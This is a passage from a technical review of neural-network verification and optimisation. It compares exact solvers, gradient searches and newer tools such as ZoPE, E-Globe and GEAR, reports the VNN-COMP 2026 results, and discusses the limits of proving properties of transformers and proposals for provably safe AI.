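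Between them, the programs solved 522 of the problems. Of these, 86 were solved only by MIPVerify, 36 only by MarabouOpt, and 3 only by bisection. Running MIPVerify and MarabouOpt side by side would therefore have solved 519, 50 more than running MIPVerify alone. On problems it didn't finish, MarabouOpt reported only a timeout, without the interval that a branch-and-bound search can supply.

MarabouOpt solved more problems than bisection in three of the four sets, as we would expect, because it runs one search instead of many. But on the digits, bisection solved twice as many as MarabouOpt. Strong and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that bisection starts with changes of up to half the limit and may never have to search the full box. This would help most when the answer is small, and some of the answers were very small. On the smallest digit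 network, a change of 0.001 was enough to make the network misread one image, while another image needed 0.048.

### Input dimension, depth and the type of problem

MIPVerify solved all of the TinyTaxiNet problems in an average of 17.5 seconds, even though the network has 128 inputs, so the number of inputs doesn't explain these results by itself. A MIP solver branches on ReLUs rather than inputs, and these networks have few ReLUs and only three layers.

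The number of ReLUs doesn't explain the results either. The digit networks in the 2021 experiment had at most 800, and MIPVerify solved less than a third of their problems. But it took only seconds on Tjeng and colleagues' much larger digit classifier, in a test that allowed changes twice as large. It probably matters that most of the larger classifier's ReLUs were stable, and that the 2021 networks were unusually deep and narrow, with 10 or 20 layers of 10 to 40 ReLUs. The bounds on their later layers may therefore have been too loose to help much.

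We can't separate these explanations with this experiment, because the families differ in depth, width, number of inputs and training all at once. The type of problem matters as well as the network. The two ACAS Xu sets use the same 45 networks, but MarabouOpt led MIPVerify by 36 problems when the task was to find the smallest change and by only 7 when it was to find the largest output.

Some of MarabouOpt's lead may come from tightening the neurons' bounds before it searches, rather than from the search itself. It took about 900 seconds on many of the ACAS Xu perturbation problems because it solved them soon after it finished this tightening. Both programs tighten bounds on each neuron's weighted sum, but MarabouOpt also tightens bounds on the neuron's output.

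### Why the total times are misleading

Strong and colleagues also reported the total time that each program spent on the problems it solved. These totals are a poor comparison of speed because they cover different problems. For the largest outputs of the ACAS Xu networks, MIPVerify's total was 1,169 seconds and MarabouOpt's was 61,864 seconds, about 50 times as long, but MarabouOpt's total includes hard problems on which MIPVerify ran out of time. If we count two hours for every unsolved problem, the totals become about 649,000 seconds for MIPVerify and 659,000 for MarabouOpt, a difference of less than 2%. Even these totals are too low, because the unsolved problems would have taken more than two hours each, and nobody knows how much more.

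On the digits, MarabouOpt had the lowest total time of the three programs, 13,209 seconds, because it solved only 14 problems. On TinyTaxiNet, which allows a fairer comparison, MIPVerify was clearly faster. It solved all 180 problems in 3,150 seconds, while MarabouOpt took 6,144 seconds to solve 126 of them.

The experiment tested the programs as they were at the time. Neither used a GPU, and Marabou later gained a tighter method for computing bounds.

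### How close gradient search came

Strong and colleagues also ran three gradient methods on the output-maximisation problems and compared the results with the true maxima. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step to the edge of the permitted box, in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, while PGD takes many smaller steps. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps it choose its next step. The table shows the time per problem.

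| Method | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.13 s | 0.14 s | 0.31 s |
| PGD | 0.19 s | 0.23 s | 0.96 s |
| L-BFGS | 0.35 s | 68.7 s | 5,893 s |

The mean running time for L-BFGS is high because an implementation fault made a few runs extremely slow. The gradient methods often came close to the true maximum, with L-BFGS usually the closest, but they fell far short on some problems. The large shortfalls were among the problems with high true maxima, where an underestimate could do the most harm, although this pattern may partly reflect the different scales of the networks' outputs.

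Strong and colleagues could measure the shortfall only on problems that at least one exact program had solved. These include all the TinyTaxiNet problems, but up to 83 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems have no known maximum. They therefore couldn't test whether gradient search does worse on the unsolved problems. It may, since a function that is hard to bound may also have more local peaks where a search can get stuck.

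Gradient search is the sensible place to start when looking for failures. If it finds one, an engineer needs an exact optimiser only to learn how much worse the output can get. Gradient search is also often accurate enough for choosing between two draft designs, but a guarantee requires a proved upper bound.

### ZoPE: splitting the input box quickly

None of the later studies discussed below reran the 785 problems, so we have to judge progress from different tests. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes an optimiser for networks with few inputs. It splits the input box instead of the ReLUs and computes each bound as quickly as possible so that it can examine many boxes.

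ZoPE computes its bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope is a flat-sided set that is symmetric about its centre. It consists of the points we can reach by starting at the centre and adding each direction in a fixed list, multiplied by some number from −1 to 1. ZoPE passes a zonotope through the network layer by layer. A stable ReLU causes no error. For an unstable ReLU, ZoPE replaces the function with a band between two parallel lines and adds one new direction to cover the width of the band.

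In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 3, the bands are

0.75x ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 and 0.5(x − 1) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5(x − 1) + 1.

Using the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ gives

f(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − (x − 1) = 1.75 − 0.25x,

which is at most 2, at x = −1. This bound is looser than the triangle's 1.5, but the program needs no linear-programming solver to find it. To maximise a linear function over a zonotope, it takes the value at the centre and adds the size of the effect of each direction.

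ZoPE gets an incumbent by running the network on the centre of the box, here x = 1, where the output is 1. It then halves the box along its longest side. As with the triangle relaxation, the bound falls to 1 on both halves, which proves that 1 is the maximum.

The ZoPE paper compares ZoPE with three verifiers, Marabou, nnenum and ERAN, on a standard ACAS Xu property that amounts to maximising one output. Every program ran on one processor core with a limit of 300 seconds per network. ZoPE was about 25 times faster than the next fastest. On three other properties it was only about as fast as the others, because it sometimes had to solve a linear program for a box. The comparison may be a little unfair to ERAN, because its settings were better suited to several cores and it sometimes stopped with an error before the time limit.

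A second experiment compared ZoPE with mixed-integer programming (MIP) on a network that joins an image generator to an aircraft controller. The generator has four inputs, two of which describe the aircraft's position and heading, and it produces the camera image that the controller takes as input. For each of 25 regions of the input space, both methods had to maximise a measure of how hard the controller steers. The MIP method first divided the possible positions and headings into a grid, then solved one MIP problem for each cell.

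| Method | Total time for 25 problems |
|---|---|
| MIP, 3 × 3 grid | 3,728 s |
| MIP, 5 × 5 grid | 1,171 s |
| MIP, 10 × 10 grid | 1,610 s |
| MIP, 15 × 15 grid | 2,473 s |
| ZoPE | 13.5 s |

A coarse grid gives loose bounds and makes each MIP hard to solve, while a fine grid produces too many MIPs. ZoPE chooses where to split as it runs, so it can use small boxes only where they are needed. It was more than 85 times faster than the best grid.

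ZoPE can also compare two networks, for example to find how far a compressed network's output can be from the original's on the same input. For each box of inputs, it finds a separate box containing each network's outputs and computes the greatest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. This can overestimate the difference because it ignores that both networks receive the same input, but the error shrinks as the input boxes do. Strong and colleagues used ZoPE to compare an image generator with four layers of 256 ReLUs to a compressed version with two layers of 128.

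They expect ZoPE to scale poorly to networks with many inputs. They also tried using gradients to find better incumbents than the centre point, but this made little difference to the running time because most of the optimality gap came from the bounds.

### E-Globe: better incumbents and tighter proofs

E-Globe, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, puts much more effort into the incumbent. It looks for a minimum, with β-CROWN providing the lower bounds, and finds good inputs by writing each ReLU as

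a = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0,

where a is the weighted sum and h the output. The last condition forces p or q to be zero. If a = −0.5, for instance, then p = 0 and q = 0.5, so the output is 0, as it should be. No 0-or-1 variables are needed, but the condition pq = 0 isn't linear. E-Globe therefore passes the problem to a solver for nonlinear programs, which finds a local minimum that may not be the global one.

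If every neuron is clearly active or inactive at the nonlinear program's solution, that solution is the best input in its linear region. The activation pattern there is also a clue to where the true minimum lies, so E-Globe favours splits that agree with it. Solving the nonlinear program is slow compared with bound propagation, so E-Globe does it only occasionally. It starts each solve from the previous solution, which made the solver two to five times faster in one test.

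Li and colleagues tested the search for good inputs on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Their network had 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. The table compares their nonlinear program with PGD. The error is the average distance from the true minimum, which they computed with a MIP solver.

| Largest change per input | PGD: bounds obtained | PGD: error | E-Globe: bounds obtained | E-Globe: error |
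|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 42% | 0.204 | 100% | 0.003 |

The percentages make PGD look worse than it is. Li and colleagues count PGD as having no bound when it finds no counterexample, although an attack that keeps its best input always gives a valid upper bound on the minimum. Some of the images may also have had no counterexample to find. The errors are better evidence, and they are much smaller for E-Globe. However, the nonlinear program is much slower. It took up to 30 seconds on images with fewer than about 180 unstable ReLUs, while PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image.

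Li and colleagues also compared the nonlinear program with a MIP solver. With more than about 120 unstable ReLUs, the MIP solver was typically a hundred times slower, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit. But the MIP solver proves that its answer is the minimum, which the nonlinear program cannot do, so a fair comparison has to include the time E-Globe spends on its lower bounds.

The comparison between E-Globe and the MIP solver used a single image, which took the MIP solver more than 2,000 seconds. E-Globe's reported speedup was two to three orders of magnitude, and it was larger when E-Globe was allowed to stop at a wider gap. One image is very little evidence for the whole system, and the network was small and only 57% accurate. E-Globe also stops after a fixed number of rounds even if the gap is still wide, so Li and colleagues class it as incomplete.

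On that image, E-Globe found an input close to the true minimum in the first few rounds, and almost all the later progress came from raising the lower bound. So although E-Globe is much better than ZoPE at finding incumbents, it also spent most of its effort on the proof.

### GEAR: bound propagation as a general optimiser

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), released in November, turns fast bound propagation, which was developed for neural networks, into a general-purpose global optimiser. It handles problems with continuous variables, each between fixed limits, and with nonlinear objectives and constraints containing terms such as products, logarithms and sines. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses a GPU to bound thousands of subproblems at once.

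A network verifier usually deals with a simple box of inputs, whereas general problems have other constraints that the bounds must take into account. Zhou and colleagues give a small example: minimise x for x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½. A program that bounds only the objective gets a lower bound of 0 on every box that contains 0, however many times it splits. GEAR adds a multiple of the constraint to the objective:

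x + λ(½ − x), with λ ≥ 0.

As with β-CROWN's multipliers for splits, the added term is never positive at a point that satisfies the constraint, so the lower bound stays valid. With λ = 1, the expression equals ½ everywhere, which is the exact answer. For ReLU networks, this could help with minimum perturbation, where the requirement that the output be bad is such a constraint.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems from two standard collections. They gave it one GPU and an eight-core processor, and ran six established global solvers on the same processor. Each program had 180 seconds per problem to find a point that satisfied every constraint and prove that the point's value was within a relative gap of 0.01% of the optimum.

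| Program | Problems solved, out of 505 |
|---|---|
| GEAR | 421 |
| Gurobi | 401 |
| SCIP | 364 |
| BARON | 297 |
| Xpress | 296 |
| Couenne | 282 |
| LindoGlobal | 274 |

GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi didn't, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR didn't. GEAR also solved 16 problems that none of the six other solvers did, all of which contain exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. GEAR was much slower on easy problems. Where both finished, the fastest established solver typically took well under a tenth of a second and GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds, partly because it needs a few seconds to start. GEAR didn't solve any problem with more than 1,000 variables.

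Zhou and colleagues built GEAR up from a typical verifier and counted the problems solved at each stage, which shows what a verifier needs to become a good optimiser. The benchmarks are general nonlinear programs rather than neural networks, so they don't show how fast GEAR would maximise a ReLU network. In the table, an "optimal point" satisfies the constraints and matches the known optimal value, whether or not the solver could prove it optimal.

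| Components | Optimal points found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation and PGD | 56 | 0 |
| Adding simplification and standard solver components | 396 | 219 |
| Adding a GPU search for points that satisfy the constraints | 471 | 269 |
| Adding bounds that use the constraints | 472 | 366 |
| Adding tighter relaxations | 478 | 410 |
| Adding a better splitting rule | 478 | 421 |

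The basic verifier solved none of the problems, even though its attack found the optimum of 56. Like Marabou before its conversion into MarabouOpt, it searched only for counterexamples and did not record the best point found so far. With the last three additions, the program solved 152 more problems but found only seven more optimal points. It had therefore already found the optimum for most of the newly solved problems, but had been unable to prove it.

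A good search often finds the best input long before any program can prove it is the best. This fits what happened with ZoPE and E-Globe, and with the many cases in 2021 in which gradient search came close to the true maximum.

### Walking from one linear region to the next

*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) describes a method for networks too large for an exact optimiser, which aims to find better inputs than plain gradient search does. The method picks a random starting input and, like Sherlock's local search, solves a linear program for the best point in the linear region around it. That point is usually on the region's edge, where some neurons have a weighted sum of exactly zero. The method then solves a small MIP in which only those neurons may change state, which covers all the regions that meet at that point.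 It repeats this step until no neighbouring region contains a better point.

They compared this search with four exact MIP encodings on randomly generated networks with one or two layers of 100 ReLUs, and gave every method an hour. On the one-layer networks, the search often equalled the best encoding and otherwise beat it. On the two-layer networks with 20 or more inputs, it always found an output 4% to 23% higher than the best from any exact encoding. With 1,000 inputs, it reached 7.50, while the best encoding reached 6.09. The exact solvers had clearly not finished on these networks, so the comparison is between the best outputs each method had found within the hour.

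The two approaches can also be combined. When Perakis and Tsiourvas gave the MIP solvers a starting point from a simpler version of their search, every encoding produced a solution within the hour, whereas some had found none without it. The basic encoding's result on the two-layer network with 1,000 inputs rose from 5.97 to 6.92, but on the network with 10 inputs the same encoding finished with a worse value than it had without the starting point.

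Perakis and Tsiourvas prove that their search finds the true maximum with probability 1 if it runs forever, because there are finitely many regions and random sampling eventually reaches the right one. This guarantee doesn't help much when the search has to stop. If the best region occupies a billionth of the input space, a random input will land in it about once in a billion tries, and the program cannot detect whether one already has. They also estimate how many samples are needed, but the estimate depends on a statistical model fitted to the values found so far.

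Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, look for steps that need less computation and so would suit larger networks. They compare gradient methods with an earlier method that solves a linear program in each region, then moves slightly past the best point into the next region. In the running example, the earlier method would go straight from x = 0.2 to x = 1, step just past it, find that the best point in the new region is also x = 1, and stop.

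Their own method takes gradient steps instead, which need no linear-programming solver. When progress stalls, it restarts from a randomly shifted copy of the best input found so far. A second version also calculates how far the input can move before some ReLU switches. At x = 0.2, the second neuron's weighted sum is −0.8 and rises at the same rate as x, so the next region is 0.8 away. If the planned step is small compared with this distance, the method takes a longer one to avoid moving slowly across a region where the gradient is tiny.

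Tong and colleagues tested 36 network designs, with 10 to 1,000 inputs and two to eight layers of 100 to 10,000 ReLUs. The largest had 80,000 ReLUs. They generated 20 networks of each design and ran each method for two hours per network on one processor core. They tuned the gradient methods in advance on separate networks of the same design.

Both new versions beat ordinary projected gradient search overall. The version that adjusts its steps did best on networks with six or eight layers and on those with 100 or more inputs, but it did worse than the simpler version on two-layer networks. The linear-programming method did best on some of the smallest networks and improved relative to the others when given more time. Its steps take longer but usually make more progress, so it is a reasonable choice for networks small enough to allow many steps.

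All of these networks had random, untrained weights, despite the paper's title. Tong and colleagues chose random weights to match earlier work, including that of Perakis and Tsiourvas, and argue that random functions make the results more representative. But training can change a network's structure a great deal, as the effect of L1 regularisation on the share of stable ReLUs showed. The random weights also make gradients shrink as networks get deeper, which is the problem the adjustable steps address. The adjustable steps might therefore help less on a trained network whose gradients don't shrink this way.

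The experiment also compares the methods only with one another. Nobody has proved what the maximum of these networks is, so the best value found could be within 1% of the maximum or only half of it. Running the same methods on networks small enough for an exact optimiser would measure the shortfall there, though the shortfall might differ on networks with 80,000 ReLUs.

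## Competition results and the size of network that can be handled

The best evidence on how large a network a proof can cover comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared yes/no verifiers every year since 2020.

### How the competition works

Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical instance, the property is that no small change to a given photograph changes a classifier's answer. The program has to prove the property or return a counterexample within the time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits usually total no more than six hours.

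Teams choose between rented Amazon machines that cost the same, some with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. In 2026 the eight highest-placed programs all ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU. Teams also supply their own settings, so the results show what a program can do when experts have tuned it.

A program gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout. There is no bonus for finishing early. The organisers rescale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark with 1,080 instances counts no more than one with 12. A program with a score of 100 may not have solved every instance. On a traffic-sign benchmark in 2026, the winner got 100 for finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no program proved any of the other nine.

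### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report results for thirteen programs. The main ranking covered 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Program | Score | Instances solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

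α,β-CROWN, the GPU program described earlier, had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new. The organisers marked none of its answers wrong. An older verifier from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh, although it used no GPU and entered only about half the benchmarks.

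Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a basic program, as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It does not use branch and bound, but it still solved 46% of the instances.

On the harder image benchmarks, SuperSimple matched the winner, α,β-CROWN, at finding counterexamples but was useless for proofs. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, both found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. This outcome was likely because the benchmark's designers had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove. Still, the result fits the experiments with optimisers, where the proof was also the hard part.

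The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have become easy to verify. The benchmark has 186 instances, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In the original experiments, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

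### Why parameter count predicts little

The largest network verified in the 2026 ranking is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The table compares this result with α,β-CROWN's results on some other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
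| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16, yet the program failed on more than a third of their instances. They are a special case because they contain operations other than ReLUs, but the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers were also harder than VGG16.

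As in the earlier experiments, the difficulty of a problem depends on how many ReLUs are unstable for the permitted inputs. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves nearly all the network's ReLUs stable. The lattice networks are large, but most of their weights are zero, and they have only two inputs, so a program can split the input box into smaller boxes.

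A benchmark made with a program called ReluSplitter comes close to a controlled experiment on this. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but stable ReLUs become unstable. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose weighted sum a always lies between 2 and 5. It is always active, so its output is a. But for every a,

a = 3 + ReLU(a − 3) − ReLU(3 − a).

If we replace the neuron with the right-hand side, the network computes the same function, so its maximum is unchanged. But it now has two ReLUs that switch at a = 3, which makes the problem harder. This benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

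How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Certified training adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove its answers are stable, typically by penalising loose bounds. Kaulen trained six networks this way, using two seven-layer image classifier designs, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "Proved" means the network classifies the image correctly and no permitted change alters the label.

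| Images | Largest change per pixel | Design | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

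In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tests timed out. The largest input changes, 8/255, had the fewest timeouts, even though a larger set of inputs normally makes verification harder. The networks tested at that size had been trained for it, which also made them much less accurate.

The timeouts matter most for the first two networks, because they leave it unclear which is more robust. The share of images on which the network is robust is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard design, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The lower figure in each range is what α,β-CROWN proved, and the upper figure also counts the unsettled images as robust. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck for this line of research, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantee in a reasonable time.

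The competition used 60 of these tests, ten per network. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Kaulen had picked the tests to be hard, which helps explain why these results look far worse than a 5% timeout rate. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve three of every ten within 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed an average of only about six minutes per test.

Parameter count does matter for memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard bound-propagation programs must keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. The coefficients can take up far more memory than the weights. If a program bounds 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 neurons in an earlier layer, a full table of coefficients has ten billion entries, or 40 GB at four bytes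 each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two methods from large-model training to spread these tables over several GPUs. This lets larger networks fit in memory but does not reduce the number of subproblems in a search.

### From a verdict to a maximum

These results are only indirectly relevant to optimisation. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. At best, each of these answers gives an upper or a lower bound on a maximum, but not both.

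In the 2021 experiment, the best of three exact optimisers solved 97 of the 180 output-maximisation problems on the ACAS Xu networks, with two hours for each. In 2026, three verifiers settled every yes/no question on ACAS Xu in under two minutes. Some of that gain comes from GPUs and five years of better methods, but some may come from easier questions, since it is much easier to decide whether the output can exceed a threshold when that threshold is far from the true maximum. If every verifier call finished within 116 seconds, bisection with 15 calls would find a maximum in 29 minutes at most. However, the later calls use thresholds very near the maximum, and the competition doesn't test whether the verifiers would finish those in time.

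### What breaks in a language model

Language models are transformers, and an exact solver for ReLU networks can't handle a standard transformer, however small. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A series of blocks then updates these lists. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

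An attention layer sets how much each token draws on every other. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. An analyst can drop a softmax at the end of a classifier but not this one, because later layers use the weights themselves. Normalisation layers divide each token's numbers by a measure of their spread, and many language models replace the ReLU with a smooth curve. The resulting network has no linear regions to search. As *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out, exponentials and divisions lie outside linear arithmetic, so no mixed-integer program with linear constraints can represent these layers exactly.

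Attention outputs can still be bounded. Suppose a token draws on two others, and the difference between their scores lies between −1 and 1. Softmax then gives each of them a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. If both carry the value 1, the true output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it returns the range from 0.54 to 1.46. Bound propagation gives tighter bounds by enclosing softmax and the other curved functions between straight lines, much as it does with ReLUs. But straight lines can't match a curved function exactly over a whole range, and fixing ReLUs as active or inactive can't close the remaining gap. Splitting the input box could close it in principle, but the box has many dimensions, since GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers for every token.

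Text raises a separate problem, because the methods in this report search over continuous sets and words are discrete. If a sentence has ten words and each could be any of five synonyms, there are almost ten million versions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) avoids listing them by replacing each word with the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. A proof over these sets covers every version of the sentence. But most points in the sets correspond to no word, so a counterexample may not be a real sentence, and the maximum over the sets may be higher than the maximum over real sentences.

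### What verifiers have proved about text and transformers

The competition's one language benchmark, safeNLP, does not involve verifying a transformer. Its two safety tasks are recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and handling medical queries, where bad advice could do harm. An existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs labels it as positive or negative. To make each instance, the designers took a positive sentence, generated variants by changing characters and words and by having a chatbot rephrase it, and took the smallest box containing their embeddings. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box as positive.

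α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 20 seconds for each. The property held in 418 and failed in 662. So even after training against attacks on boxes like these, the classifiers failed on 61% of them. Some of the failures may lie at points that match no real sentence. The 418 proofs have a gap of their own. They cover only the small classifier, and nothing bounds what the large embedding model does, so a new way of asking the question could land outside the box.

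*NLP Verification* (2024), the study of methods that led to safeNLP, reviews earlier attempts to verify networks that process text. In those attempts, zonotopes gave much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, so they could handle deeper networks.

The vision transformers in the competition contain softmax, but their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced the usual normalisation with a kind that is linear once training ends. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A program called ACT reported that all 200 were true and received the full 100 points. That result calls for caution because the designers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly reported properties as true would probably not be penalised here. ACT also lost points for wrong answers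 on other benchmarks. Its result on the vision transformers accounts for most of the gap between α,β-CROWN's score and a perfect score.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify the next token that GPT-2 predicts when the embeddings of its input change slightly. This GPT-2 has 12 blocks, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Computing derivatives for every token's score would take too long, so the method builds a zonotope for a limited number of scores and uses a cruder bound on how fast the others can change.

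The tests used 50 samples for each size of change, and the changes were tiny, such as 0.0005 and 0.001. Changing the wording of a text would usually move its embedding much further. The method also multiplies part of its bound by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two cases that a PGD attack then showed to be wrong, so those certificates were not proofs. A larger factor would be safer, but if the only evidence for it is that attacks failed, the reliability of the result depends on how strong the attacks were.

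Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), a group that includes NeuralSAT's developers, aim in *ZonoGPT* to build an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a program can pass through a network to enclose every value the network might compute. A tight enough enclosure would show that a model's predictions stay the same over a stated set of inputs, but not that the predictions are true or harmless.

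### Whether advanced AI could come with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced AI should be held to this standard anyway. Its co-authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on both Reluplex and MarabouOpt. The paper argues that tests can't give enough assurance when a system is very capable and the stakes are high, because they cover only the situations that someone thought to try. It proposes using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of a harmful outcome.

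The programs in VNN-COMP can be seen as verifiers with a very simple world model, usually a range of values for each input. In slides from a 2025 talk, published by the Topos Institute, Matthew Daggitt divides a full proof into three parts. An environment proof shows that the whole system is safe if the network has some property stated in real-world terms, such as distances and speeds. An embedding proof translates that property into the numbers that the network takes in and puts out. A network proof shows that the network has the translated property. Environment proofs suit interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds an argument and a computer checks each step. Daggitt considers network proofs infeasible in these provers, because networks are massive and their parts have no meaning by themselves. Specialised verifiers are built to handle network proofs instead, but so far they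 can do so only for small networks and small sets of inputs.

Critics mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols, and applies to the world only as far as they describe it correctly. The threats that worry people most involve things like biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. A proof would also need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take. This seems right as far as it goes, and a better solver wouldn't help. We might prove that no image within 5% of the true one makes a car turn its wheel more than 10 degrees, but the proof doesn't rule out dirt on the lens changing the image by 6%.

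Supporters can answer that a world model needn't be exact. It can allow for more than could really happen, as a relaxation does, and the guarantee will still hold. But, also as with a relaxation, a model cautious enough to be right about people or pathogens may allow so much that nothing useful can be proved.

The other objection is scale, since the leading models are far larger than GPT-2. Max Tegmark, a physicist and another co-author of the 2024 proposal, avoids this objection in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. He urges people to drop the assumption that powerful networks will be deployed. Developers could instead have a network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program does what it should, then deploy the program. He reports tests in which AI systems succeeded on 27% of such tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and he expected rapid improvement.

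This plan is plausible for software with a clear specification, and Tegmark gives the example of a project to verify the messaging app Signal. It helps much less with the tasks that led people to use neural networks, such as recognising cats, because these have no exact specification to prove a program against. For those tasks, people still have to verify a network or do without a proof.

### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

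Daggitt's objection would be weaker if networks had meaningful parts that a proof could use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this work can shorten proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and set out to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, which is a guarantee about average performance rather than the worst case.

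The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list and count the mistakes. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model has learned to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. The program then only has to check that this mechanism outweighs everything else the model does, which takes far fewer steps.

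Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, which are small, patternless deviations of the weights from the ideal mechanism. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst cases add up, as they do in interval arithmetic. The models were also tiny, and their task was precisely defined, unlike most of what we want from a language model.

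*Certified Mechanistic Edits* applies bounds to changes in a network, such as removing a skill. For each claim about an edited network, it computes how far the input can move before the claim might fail. On a toy ReLU network, bound propagation gave the same distance as an exact solver. A softmax transformer has no exact answer to compare with, so the paper reports the proved distance and the distance at which an attack succeeds.

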